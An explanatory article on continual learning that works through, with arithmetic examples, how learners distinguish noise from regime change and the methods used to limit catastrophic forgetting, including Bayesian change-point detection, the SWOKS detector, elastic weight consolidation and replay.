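# How continually learning AI systems separate new feedback from earlier training

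## Changed feedback and what a learner can do with it

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that keep learning while in use, from a stream of experience that changes over time. In most machine learning, engineers train a model on a fixed body of data and stop training before putting it to use. Unlike a finished model, a system that keeps learning will eventually get feedback that contradicts its earlier training, and it then has to keep, change or drop the earlier lesson. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's schedule, which needs to remember the person's constant habits and still adapt when their working hours change. Psychologists and neuroscientists study the same problem in animals and people, and much of the theory comes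 from their work.

Feedback here means any signal of how good a learner's output was, such as a reward, a correct answer, a preference or a correction. A learner stores what it learns in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does with a given input. In a neural network these are mostly the strengths of the connections between units. A regime is the rule in the learner's environment that links actions or inputs to feedback during some period, and a change point is the moment when one regime replaces another. A context is the learner's internal marker for a regime, and it determines what the learner recalls and what it updates. Contexts may not match regimes, since a learner may miss a change of regime or open a new context when nothing has changed.

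### A cue that pays, stops paying and pays again

In one example, a cue such as a light is followed by one unit of reward with probability 0.9. After many trials, the probability falls to 0.1 without warning. Later it returns to 0.9.

The simplest learner for this job keeps a single number, V, as its estimate of what the cue pays, and after each trial makes the update

V ← V + a(r − V)

where r is the reward on that trial (1 or 0). The term r − V is the prediction error, the difference between the feedback that arrived and the feedback the learner expected. The learning rate a sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate. Kumar and colleagues use an update of the same form for learners that choose between options whose payoffs wander over time.

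Suppose a = 0.1 and V has settled near 0.9 when the payoff drops. Each trial then moves V, on average, a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.1, so its expected value after n trials is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.53 after six trials and 0.48 after seven, so the learner needs about seven trials to cross 0.5, where it starts to predict non-payment. If the low payoff lasts, V settles near 0.1, and by the same arithmetic it takes about seven more trials to rise back above 0.5 once the high payoff returns.

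A new learner that started at 0.1 and had never seen the cue highly rewarded would also need seven. The first learner's long experience of high reward therefore gives it no advantage, because V holds only one value, and once that value is 0.1, V retains no trace of having been 0.9.

Raising the learning rate doesn't help with this. At a = 0.5 the expected value reaches the halfway mark after one trial, but a single unlucky miss in the good regime lowers V from 0.9 to 0.45, compared with 0.81 at a = 0.1. The faster learner also loses the old value faster. In *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*, Pisupati and Niv (2022) describe this as a general property of standard reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), in which "fast learning implies fast forgetting".

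### Four reasons for a contradiction

When the light comes on and no reward follows, at least four things may have happened, and they call for different responses.

An unrewarded trial may be due to chance, since one trial in ten goes unrewarded even in the good regime. In that case, the learner should barely respond. Researchers who work on data streams call a regime a "concept" and a change of regime "concept drift", which by definition excludes chance variation. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), for instance, does not count one-off outliers or noise as drift.

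The reward may be drifting slowly. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes incremental drift, where the rule changes through a series of intermediate rules, from gradual drift, where the old and new rules operate side by side for a while and the new one applies increasingly often. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives an example of gradual drift in which a reader increasingly prefers real-estate news as she becomes more interested in buying a flat. Early in gradual drift, an item that follows the new rule is easy to mistake for random noise. In both kinds of drift, the old values become outdated, so it helps a learner to follow the recent ones.

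Feedback may also change because the world has switched to another regime, and it may later switch back. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learns to drive a taxi and meets quite different traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening rush. If the program adjusts greedily to the current pattern, it undoes what it learned about the others, which will all return the next day.

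The remaining possibility is that the earlier lesson was always wrong. Someone may have mislabelled the picture, the training text may have contained a false statement, or the person who rated the answer may have misread the question. Nothing in the world has changed, so classifications of drift don't cover this case, but it matters a lot for what the learner should store. Keeping the old lesson for possible later use is right for the lunchtime traffic but wrong for the false statement, which was never true and may resurface.

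A single unrewarded trial fits all four explanations. More trials can distinguish chance from change, but they can't show whether the old regime will return, because that depends on the future, so a learner has to assume something about how its environment changes. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that an environment that could change in any way at all would give no consistent signal to learn from. Most work therefore assumes one of two forms of change. In the slow form, the rule changes by at most a constant C times the elapsed time, |f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| ≤ C|t − t′|, where f(i, t) is the rule's output for input i at time t. In the piecewise form, the rule stays the same for a while and then jumps, as it does for the light. Khetarpal and colleagues also describe another view, in which the laws of the world never change and the learner merely fails to observe part of the world's state. On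 that view, a hidden switch controls the light, and the learner has to work out which way it is set.

### When forgetting is harmless and when it costs

Pisupati and Niv sort learning problems into three settings, and illustrate them with a shopper looking for cookies in a grocery store. In the static setting, the cookies never move, so every visit gives evidence about the same location and the shopper's estimate of the best route can converge. In the changing setting, the store occasionally moves the cookies. Only the current location matters, so the shopper should track it and can safely forget the earlier ones. In the third setting, changes can reverse. For example, construction in the cookie aisle might move the cookies elsewhere until the work ends. A shopper who kept the old route instead of overwriting it can then use it again without having to relearn it.

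The single-number learner suits the changing setting well. Forgetting the value 0.9 would have done no harm if the light had stayed at 0.1 permanently. Because the good regime returns, the learner loses seven trials, and it would lose seven more at every later return.

Seven trials on the wrong side of 0.5 make up about 14% of the learner's time if each regime lasts fifty trials, but less than 1% if each lasts a thousand. Similar arithmetic underlies Kumar and colleagues' argument that a learner with limited resources should discard some of what it knows. They propose judging a continual learner by its long-run average reward, subject to a limit on computation per time step. Performance on an old task that never comes back adds nothing to that average, and the memory and computation used to preserve it could have gone to something useful. The field's standard worry is catastrophic forgetting,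 a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks after a network trains on new ones. Kumar and colleagues think "catastrophic" is the wrong word for losing information that won't be needed again.

The experiment used small neural networks and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each task scrambled the pixels in its own fixed order and also shuffled the labels. One scrambling recurred in every second task, and the others each appeared once. Two of the learners differed only in the size of their replay buffer, a store of past examples that the network trains on alongside new ones. One buffer held a million examples and the other held a thousand. The learner with the smaller buffer quickly forgot the tasks that appeared only once, but its average accuracy over the stream of tasks was about the same as that of the learner with the larger buffer.

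Another comparison used a learner that reset its network and emptied its store after every task, including the task that would return. It did worse than a learner that kept everything when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but nearly as well when they lasted 20,000, because relearning then took up only a small part of each task. When the experimenters shrank the hidden layers from 1,000 units towards 10, the learner that reset did better, because the tiny network that kept everything gradually lost its ability to learn.

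The experiment's design favors forgetting. Because the labels are shuffled, little learned in one task could help with another, and the wipes came exactly at the boundaries between tasks, which a learner would have to detect for itself if it weren't told. Still, the principle seems right, and the same logic applies elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues imagine electricity prices that follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A network with room for both patterns can learn each one once. A network with room for only one should relearn each season's pattern when the season arrives, even though the season will predictably return.

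How much a learner loses by forgetting a regime depends on how often the regime returns and how long relearning takes, weighed against what remembering it would have displaced. A learner can sometimes estimate these things. For example, questions about ice cream come back every summer, while questions about an official fade once the term of office ends.

### Change the old memory, protect it or start another

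When new feedback contradicts what a learner has stored, and chance doesn't explain the contradiction, the learner has three options. It can change the old memory, protect it while learning the new lesson in the same store, or start a new memory and leave the old one alone.

The single-number learner changes the old memory, and it can do so in more than one way. *Human Inductive Biases for Aversive Continual Learning* (Pisupati, Berwian and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who is bitten by one spider and then meets several that don't bite. The person may pool all the encounters and form a moderate expectation of being bitten that changes slowly, or may let the latest encounters dominate and so adapt quickly but forget the bite.

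A replay buffer protects earlier learning by having the network keep practising old examples while it learns new ones. This fails for the light. If V trains on as many stored trials from the good regime as fresh trials from the bad one, it settles around 0.5, which is wrong in both. Replay works when the same parameters can store both lessons, for example because they concern different cues. When the right answer for a single cue differs between regimes, the learner needs some way to tell which regime it is in.

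A learner that starts a new memory keeps two numbers, 0.9 and 0.1, and a context that selects between them. When the good regime returns, the learner needs only enough trials to recognise the change. In the spider example, the person attributes the harmless spiders to a separate latent cause, and the memory of the bite stays intact. A latent cause is an unobserved source that a learner infers to explain why certain experiences go together.

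An intact memory can also come back at the wrong time. Pisupati and colleagues ran an online experiment in which a scream followed one of two faces half the times it was shown. The screams then stopped. They were still absent after a break of about 15 minutes, but later returned. Of the 37 people who could be sorted into groups, 16 showed little renewed expectation of a scream after the break, and they relearned slowly when the screams returned. Another 12 raised their expectations for both faces, as if starting over. The remaining 9 again expected a scream after the original face only, even though the screams had not yet returned. These nine had adapted faster than the first group when the screams stopped, and they also relearned faster when the screams returned. The groups are small and depend on a cut-off of 15 percentage points in the ratings, so they are weak evidence of how common each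 pattern is.

### Why low performance does not show erasure

Suppose two learners both predict 0.1 for the light. One has a single V that has fallen to 0.1. The other stores both values and is using the one for the bad regime. Testing their current predictions would not distinguish them. The first learner has overwritten the old lesson, meaning that its stored parameters have changed so that nobody can recover the lesson from them. The second still holds the lesson but has lost access to it.

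*Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) distinguishes two measures that bear on this. Retention is the more common one: test the learner on the old task after it has learned a new one, and record the drop. Relearning is older, and goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Here the experimenter teaches the old material again and records how much effort it takes. The reduction, as a share of the original effort, is the savings:

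savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn

For the single-number learner, starting from 0.1 each time, that is (7 − 7)/7, or zero.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, brought the measure to neural networks. They trained a small network on 16 addition problems involving the number one, and then on 16 involving two. Five passes through the twos cut the correct answers on the ones from 16 to 2.8. Judged by retention, the network had lost most of what it had learned about the ones. But when they later retrained it on the ones, mixed with new problems involving three, accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five.

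Over 25 passes, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the brand-new threes, whereas a control network trained on both sets from the beginning learned them equally easily. The first network had therefore retained some of what it learned about the ones. But part of its rapid recovery must have come from general practice at addition, since it did about as well on the threes over the first five passes.

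*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether a language model relearns a fact it once knew faster than it learns one whose names and answer words it has merely seen. Zhou used invented facts and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model learned some facts correctly, saw only the names and answer words for others, and learned a wrong answer for a third group. After further training on other material, Zhou taught it the correct facts. In all three training runs, the model relearned the facts it had once known faster than it learned those for which it had seen only the words. A secondary calculation estimates the saving at about 18% of the updates that a wholly new fact requires. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, which suggests that practice at answering the question does not explain the result.

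The forgetting in this experiment was only partial, however, because the model still favoured the facts it had learned earlier when relearning began. When Zhou pushed the forgetting further, the difference nearly vanished, but only because the model had stopped working altogether. The result is good evidence that, in one model, a partly forgotten fact leaves more behind than its test score shows, but it doesn't establish what remains after a fact is completely forgotten.

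Savings can also build up with repeated retraining. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned ten tasks in sequence and retrained on the earlier ones each time it learned a new one. The training needed to restore a task fell with each retraining, roughly as a power law, and by the last few rounds, learning a new task hardly reduced performance on the first. The second task interfered severely with the first, but later tasks did not, so experiments that stop after two tasks may overstate how much a network would forget over a longer run.

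*Correction: in the subsection on when forgetting is harmless, the garbled sentence that begins "Still, the principle seems right" should read: "Still, the principle does not depend on that design. Kumar and colleagues also imagine electricity prices that follow one pattern in each of two seasons."*

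## Telling a real change from chance

How strongly a missed reward suggests a new regime depends on how noisy each regime is and how often regimes change.

### Noise, surprise and volatility

*Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) distinguishes expected from unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a prediction in a familiar setting. Unexpected uncertainty arises when observations violate the learner's predictions so strongly that the setting itself has probably changed. Someone who checks the weather forecast every day knows that it is sometimes wrong, which is expected uncertainty. If the forecasts suddenly become much worse, perhaps because El Niño has begun, that person has reason to rely on something else. In the example of the light, one omission in ten is expected, but five in a row would suggest that the setting has changed.

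Volatility is how often the regime changes. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues tested whether people adjust to it. Eighteen people repeatedly guessed whether a blue or a green rectangle would be correct. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, and the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first. In both orders, people used a higher learning rate in the volatile phase, so each outcome changed their estimates more.

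A Bayesian learner that estimated volatility from the same outcomes changed its learning rate by a similar amount. Behrens and colleagues report that this learner predicted 87% of people's choices, compared with 85% for a model with one fixed learning rate per person and 86% for a model with a separate rate for each phase. The margin is small, but the Bayesian learner had no fitted learning rates, while the other models had 18 and 36, respectively.

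People seem to be worse at allowing for noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning varied noise and volatility independently in a task with 70 participants. A good learner should raise its learning rate when volatility rises and lower it when noise rises. Participants raised their learning rates when volatility rose but showed no consistent response to noise, and when volatility was low, more noise raised their learning rates. A Bayesian model behaved similarly once Pulcu and Browning made its estimates of noise and volatility coarser. They conclude that people try to allow for noise but mistake some of it for volatility.

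The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred, as Yu and Dayan acknowledge, because a learner with a richer model can expect changes too. A learner whose model has the light switching about once in a hundred trials can't predict when the next switch will come, but it can allow for one.

### Why a single threshold works badly

The simplest detector declares a change whenever the size of the prediction error exceeds a threshold. This can't work for the light on single trials. With V at 0.9, every omission produces an error of −0.9, whatever its cause. A threshold below 0.9 gives a false alarm on one trial in ten throughout the good regime, and a threshold above 0.9 never gives an alarm.

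The detector could instead wait for several omissions in a row. If each omission has probability q, a run of k omissions takes (1 − qᵏ)/((1 − q)qᵏ) trials to appear, on average. That gives the following figures for the light:

| Omissions in a row required | Average trials to a false alarm (payoff 0.9) | Average trials to notice a change (payoff 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.3 |
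| 3 | 1,110 | 3.7 |

Requiring three omissions in a row looks like a good choice here, but it does badly when rewards are noisier. If the regimes gave rewards with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, three omissions in a row would occur by chance after about 51 trials of the better regime. Requiring five would extend that to nearly 600 trials, but the detector would then take more than 16 trials, on average, to detect a real change, and it would often miss a bad regime that lasted only ten trials.

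The threshold should therefore rise with the known noise. Yu and Dayan derive such a rule for a task in which a person sees several coloured arrows and then a target. One colour predicts where the target will appear, though not perfectly, and the experimenter sometimes changes the relevant colour without warning. Let e be the estimated probability that the relevant arrow points the wrong way, and u the learner's doubt that it is still following the right colour. When the arrow and the target disagree, the learner should assume a change if

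u > e / (0.5 + e)

The rule compares two explanations of the mismatch. An arrow that is still relevant is wrong with probability e, and an arrow that has become irrelevant is wrong half the time. A change is the more likely explanation when 0.5u exceeds e(1 − u), which rearranges to the rule above. The doubt u has to exceed about 2% if a relevant arrow is wrong 1% of the time, and 37.5% if it is wrong 30% of the time.

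Yu and Dayan propose that the brain signals e with the chemical messenger acetylcholine and u with norepinephrine. In their simulations, halving the acetylcholine signal made the model detect changes far too often, while halving norepinephrine made it slow to detect one switch and miss the next. They also cite an experiment in which rats on a drug that boosts norepinephrine adapted faster when the useful cues in a maze changed from spatial to visual. On their account, the drug made the rats readier to assume a change, not better at learning in general, and that readiness could hurt them in a stable maze. The simulations match the direction of the drug effects, but measuring the two signals during the task would give stronger support.

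### The belief calculation for two known regimes

A learner that already knows both regimes of the light can keep a running probability instead of counting omissions. Let b be its belief that the low-paying regime applies, and h the chance of a switch on any trial, here 0.01. Before each trial, the learner allows for a switch in either direction:

p = b(1 − h) + (1 − b)h

It then weighs the outcome. An omission has probability 0.9 in the low-paying regime and 0.1 in the other, so by Bayes' rule the new belief after an omission is

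b = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

After a reward, the 0.9 and the 0.1 change places.

Suppose the learner starts certain of the good regime. Before the first omission, p is 0.01, and afterwards b is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. Allowing for a switch raises this to 9%. A second omission raises it to 48%, and a third to 89%. If the third trial brings a reward instead, the belief falls back to 9%.

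After three unrewarded trials in a row, the Bayesian learner expects a payoff of about 0.19 on the next trial, while the single-number learner with a learning rate of 0.1 still expects 0.66. The Bayesian learner has just as large an advantage when the good regime returns, since three rewards in a row restore its belief in that regime to about 90%.

Noise determines how much each omission changes the odds, and volatility determines the odds before any omission. With reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each omission multiplies the odds of the low-reward regime by 0.9/0.1, or 9. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the factor is only 2.3, and the belief takes five omissions to pass 50%. If the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 but switches happen once in a thousand trials, the learner needs one more omission to reach roughly the same belief. If switches happen once in ten trials, a single omission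 takes it to 50%.

### When the learner doesn't know the new payoff

The two-regime learner has to know both payoffs in advance. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) removes that requirement. Its learner tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change point. Because the learner can't be sure when that change happened, it assigns a probability to every possible run length and updates these probabilities after each observation.

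The method also needs a hazard rate, which is the probability that a run ends at a given length, provided it has lasted that long. If changes are equally likely at any time and come every λ trials on average, the hazard rate is always 1/λ. A higher hazard rate makes the detector more sensitive, as *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes. Each update then goes as follows:

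1. For each possible run length, calculate how probable the new observation was, using only the data from that run.
2. Multiply the run's probability by that figure and by one minus the hazard rate. This is the growth step, in which the run becomes one observation longer.
3. Multiply the run's probability by the same figure and by the hazard rate, and add up the results for all runs. This is the reset step, which gives the probability that the run length has dropped to zero.
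4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Add the new observation to the data for each surviving run, and predict the next one by averaging the runs' predictions according to their probabilities.

Suppose a learner has seen 18 rewards and 2 omissions from the light and is 99% sure that they all belong to one run. Its hazard rate is 0.01, and it considers every payoff equally likely at the start of a new run. If omissions now follow in a row, the probability that a new run has begun rises to about 5% after the first, 16% after the second, 39% after the third and 68% after the fourth.

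This is slower than the 8%, 48% and 89% for the learner that was given both regimes, because the first omission has a probability of only 0.5, not 0.9, under a new run with an unknown payoff. Each omission also raises the omission rate expected under the old run, from 14% to 24% by the fourth. Even so, after four omissions the learner forecasts a payoff of 0.36, whereas a learner that pooled all 24 trials would still forecast 0.73.

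With a constant hazard rate, a change shows up as probability building on run lengths of one, two or three trials, so anyone using the method as an alarm has to track those short runs. The probability of a run length of zero never rises above the hazard rate, because the reset step comes before the new run has any data.

Adams and MacKay applied the method to 4,050 measurements taken during the drilling of a well, where the drops in run length matched the abrupt changes in the data. The computation per observation grows with the length of the record, but they limit it by discarding run lengths with negligible probability. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses the same update for a learner that chooses between options whose rewards can change abruptly.

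The method detects change points but doesn't recognise when an earlier regime returns. It assumes that each segment's payoff is independent of all earlier ones, so when the light goes back to 0.9, the learner estimates the payoff from scratch. To reuse its earlier learning, it would also have to store what it learned in each segment and test whether new data fit a stored regime or a new one.

### Why reward changes are harder to detect than input changes

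The learners so far only watch the light. A learner that acts has a policy, a rule for choosing its actions, which makes changes in reward harder to detect. The learner would see the light turn from white to green whatever it did, but it can notice a change in an action's reward only when it takes that action.

Suppose one lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. A learner that has settled on the first lever will notice within a few pulls if that lever's probability drops to 0.1, but it will get no evidence if the second lever starts giving a reward every time.

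The learner's own improvement can also look like a change in the world. It earns an average of 0.5 per trial while it pulls both levers equally often, and 0.86 once it pulls the better one 95% of the time. A detector that monitored average reward would register a large shift, although neither lever had changed. Keeping separate records for each lever solves the problem here, but the problem is harder to solve in a task with long sequences of actions, where the policy also determines which situations the learner reaches. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's difficulties that the learner's data shift because both the environment and the policy change.

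Changes in input are easier to detect, but they can be misleading. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two systems to predict the results of their actions in one room of a simulated four-room building, then tested them in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. One system received its position as coordinates, and its prediction errors rose in the unfamiliar rooms, partly because the new coordinates fell outside its training range. The other received distances to nearby obstacles, and its errors were much more stable. A detector based on the first system's errors would have reported a new regime when the agent had only entered another room.

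### Comparing recent experience with older experience

*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2025) presents SWOKS, a detector for changes in reward and in the effects of actions. Each data point it uses combines a reward, an action and the neural network's internal encoding of what the agent observed. If the same action in the same kind of situation starts to earn a different reward, the data points change even though the observations stay the same.

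Every 240 steps, SWOKS measures how far the latest batch of 240 points is from a batch collected 30,000 steps earlier. It approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the least movement needed to turn one batch into the other. Finding the best way to pair points in many dimensions is slow, so SWOKS projects both batches onto many lines, where sorting the points gives the best pairing, and combines the results.

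SWOKS then compares the latest 125 distances with the 125 before them. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and declares a change when the p-value falls below 0.001. A detector that runs this test indefinitely would still produce false alarms. To reduce them, Dick and colleagues multiply the older distances by 1.1 before the comparison, so that a small increase doesn't count. They chose this factor from preliminary trials and did not determine the resulting false-alarm rate.

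After SWOKS detects a change, it checks whether the task is new. The data from an earlier task depended on the policy the agent was using then, so the agent runs each stored policy in turn and tests whether the results differ significantly from the old record. If they don't, SWOKS reuses the old label. If no stored policy gives a match, it creates a new label. Each policy has its own mask, a set of values that selects which parts of a fixed network are active, so training on one task doesn't change the masks for the others.

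Detection takes time, and in the meantime the agent trains the old task's policy on data from the new task. SWOKS therefore saves a copy of the current policy every 50 training iterations. When it detects a change, it replaces the old task's policy with an earlier copy. Any learner that stores separate memories needs a way to undo its latest updates, because even a correct detection comes too late to protect the old memory. SWOKS also ignores possible changes for the first 50,000 steps of a task, when the agent's rapid learning would look like a change.

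The clearest test used four tasks that had the same observations and action effects and differed only in where the reward was. The agent went through the four tasks in sequence twice. Averaged over five runs, SWOKS appeared to learn all four, while task-free continual learning (TFCL), which trains one network without task labels, could not maintain its performance on all of them. But TFCL did not have separate masks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from detection and how much from separate storage.

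Dick and colleagues also tested a simulated running robot under normal conditions, with a faulty joint, in wind and at a higher target speed, changing the condition every 40,000 steps. A rival method, 3RL, learned a single policy that worked fairly well in all four conditions. Another, MBCD, also separates tasks but sometimes gave similar ones the same label, which lowered its reward in this test. Dick and colleagues show the results as reward curves over five runs, without a table of scores, so the size of any advantage is hard to judge. The timing of detection is also unclear, because the listed settings turn it off for 50,000 steps, which is longer than each of the robot's tasks.

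The detector is sensitive to its settings, and its accuracy is only loosely tied to the agent's performance. Raising the factor from 1.1 to 1.4 made SWOKS label all four tasks in the first experiment as task 1. In a grid world with three layouts, it labelled the second task as the first in one run, with no loss of reward. It labelled the third correctly, but the agent never learned to solve it.

### When the change is gradual

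Suppose the light's payoff falls gradually from 0.9 to 0.1 over a hundred trials instead of dropping at once. The single-number learner tracks this decline well. The payoff falls by 0.008 per trial, and with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate lags the true payoff by about 0.08 on average.

The two-regime learner does much worse. Halfway through the slide, the true payoff is 0.5, but the learner can only explain the outcomes as a mixture of 0.9 and 0.1. Rewards and omissions are equally common, so its belief swings back and forth between the two regimes. The run-length method is more flexible because it can treat the slide as a series of short runs, but it still wrongly assumes that payoffs stay constant between jumps.

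SWOKS can also fail to detect a slow change. Each distance compares the present with a point a fixed interval earlier, so if the task drifts at a steady rate, the distances stay about the same and the test has no rise to detect. The distances would rise when the drift starts, but SWOKS is unlikely to register a rise of under 10%. Experimenters exploit a similar weakness in animals when they phase out an unpleasant outcome gradually to avoid signalling a change.

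Lowering the thresholds would catch more of these cases but also cause more false alarms. Detecting a switch is also the wrong goal for a steady drift, because there is no second regime to store. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (2023) therefore doesn't assume that contexts come in discrete pieces. A light whose value slides down and later returns to 0.9 is harder to handle, because the learner has to follow the slide without losing the old value.

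### When regimes look the same until the learner acts

Dick and colleagues describe an agent in a square arena with a reward in one of the four corners. The arena looks the same wherever the reward is, so if the reward disappears from its usual corner, the agent can find it only by visiting the others. If the reward is equally likely to be in any of those three corners and is always there when the agent reaches the right one, the agent needs two visits on average. With a hundred possible places, it would need fifty. If the reward sometimes failed to appear, one visit to each place wouldn't be enough.

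Dick and colleagues argue that this is a property of the problem rather than a weakness of their detector. That seems right, because no analysis of past data can distinguish between regimes that predict the same data. If the observations offer some clue, the agent could first try the policies from the most similar earlier tasks. Otherwise, it has to act to find out which regime it is in.

A learner that stops acting loses even that chance. Suppose the light pays only if the learner presses a lever, and each press costs 0.3. In the low-paying regime, pressing loses money, so both learners eventually stop. The single-number learner never starts again, because V doesn't change without new outcomes. The two-regime learner allows for the possibility that the regime has switched unseen. If it gave the low-paying regime a 99% probability when it stopped, that probability drifts towards 50% and falls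 below 75% after about 34 trials. Pressing is then worth the cost again on average, so the learner presses again without having seen any sign of change.

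## Overwriting in a shared network and the methods that limit it

After a learner detects a change, it still has to learn the new rule. A neural network usually does this by adjusting the same weights, or connection strengths, that it used to learn the old one. Each weight affects the network's answers to many inputs, so the network can apply what it learned about one input to similar ones. But training on one input can also change the answers to others, which is how catastrophic forgetting happens.

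### How one training step affects an old task

Networks learn by gradient descent. A loss L measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples, and the gradient g records how fast that loss would rise as each weight increased. Training moves the weights θ a small step against the gradient. For a step on new data, with step size η,

θ′ = θ − η g_new

A small move changes the old loss by roughly the old gradient times the move, so

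L_old(θ′) − L_old(θ) ≈ g_old · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, the two tasks need conflicting changes to the weights, and a training step on the new task raises the old task's loss. If it is zero, as happens when the tasks rely on different weights, the step leaves the old loss unchanged to first order. If it is positive, the step also lowers the old loss.

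Suppose a small network predicts a reward of s + l for a light and s + t for a tone, so both predictions use the weight s. Training on the light has set s and l to 0.45 each and left t at 0, so the network predicts 0.9 for the light and 0.45 for the tone. The actual reward for the tone is 0.1. Each training step on the tone changes s and t equally, so they end at 0.275 and −0.175. The prediction for the tone is now correct, but the prediction for the light has fallen to 0.725, even though the network had no further trials with the light.

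This effect does not appear in the formula at first, because g_old is zero when the network has learned the old task perfectly. It appears once the weights have moved. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for s is the prediction minus the payoff. When the predictions have fallen to 0.8 for the light and 0.25 for the tone, the gradients are −0.1 and 0.15. Their product is −0.015, so the next step raises the light's loss by about 0.015η. Over a long run of training, the increase in the old loss depends on how steeply that loss curves upwards around its minimum.

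The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to overwriting in 1989. They trained a network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, and then on 17 involving two. After one round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones correctly. At first, it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units, adjusting the learning rate and freezing some connections, but none of these changes solved the problem.

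### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes a weight harder to change the more the old task depends on it. When the old task ends, the learner saves its weights θ* and estimates an importance F_i for each one. During the new task it minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

F_i, which comes from the Fisher information, is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the network's output changes with weight i, measured on the old task's data. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty uses squares because the old loss is flat at its minimum, so its rise nearby depends mainly on the squared distance moved. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a penalty of the same form from how far a model's outputs move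 on an old task.

In the example of the light and the tone, the importance of t is zero because the prediction for the light doesn't depend on it. EWC therefore makes the whole correction by changing t. The weight falls to −0.35, the prediction for the tone reaches 0.1 and the prediction for the light stays at 0.9. The weights in a large network can rarely be divided this neatly between predictions. EWC also scores each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the combined effect of changing several weights.

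EWC needs a signal when one task ends and the next begins, because that is when it saves θ* and measures F. If the signal comes late, EWC will protect weights that the new feedback has already altered.

Protection can also slow new learning. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model on a series of simulated manipulation tasks. On one set of tasks, the model finished with an average success rate of 81.2% without protection and 66.1% with EWC. It forgot less than one percentage point in either case, so EWC had little forgetting to prevent and made the model worse at learning new tasks.

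Where forgetting is severe, protecting weights can help, but the benefit depends heavily on which weights are protected and how changes to them are penalised. Luo and colleagues trained a model that handles images and text on five reasoning tasks in turn. Their method protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises the absolute size of any further change. It raised final average accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, and applying a squared penalty to the weights their method selected gave 57.4%. Luo and colleagues suggest that a squared penalty lets many protected weights drift slightly, and these small changes add up. Like EWC, their method requires information about where each task ends.

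### Replaying old examples

Replay works on the gradient instead of the weights. If each step uses an old batch as well as a new one, the old loss changes by about

−η (g_old · g_new + |g_old|²)

The added term always lowers the old loss, and it grows as performance on the old task gets worse. In the example, alternating trials of the light and the tone would move the shared weight in both directions until the network reached values that fit both cues.

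Many replay methods, unlike a plain buffer of the most recent experiences, need to know where one task ends and the next begins, because they reserve space for each task or choose what to store when a task ends. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested one such method on a language model that learned eight tasks in sequence. Without replay, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points between when the model learned each task and the end of the sequence. Replaying stored correct answers, in an amount equal to 1% of the new data, reduced the drop to 4.3 points, and replaying the model's own best answers to the old questions reduced it to 2.3.

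The method selects those answers using the old task's scoring rule, which is sensible as long as the rule still holds. If the rule has changed, the method would select outdated answers and train the model on them again.

### When one input has two right answers

EWC and replay both assume that some setting of the weights suits the old and new tasks together. For the light and the tone, one exists. When the light itself goes from paying 0.9 to paying 0.1, none does, which is why replay would leave the single-number learner at about 0.5. Over equal amounts of both regimes, the average squared error of a prediction V is

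½[(V − 0.9)² + (V − 0.1)²] = (V − 0.5)² + 0.16

The error is smallest at V = 0.5. Adding units does not change this, because a network of any size with fixed weights and no other input gives a single output for the light.

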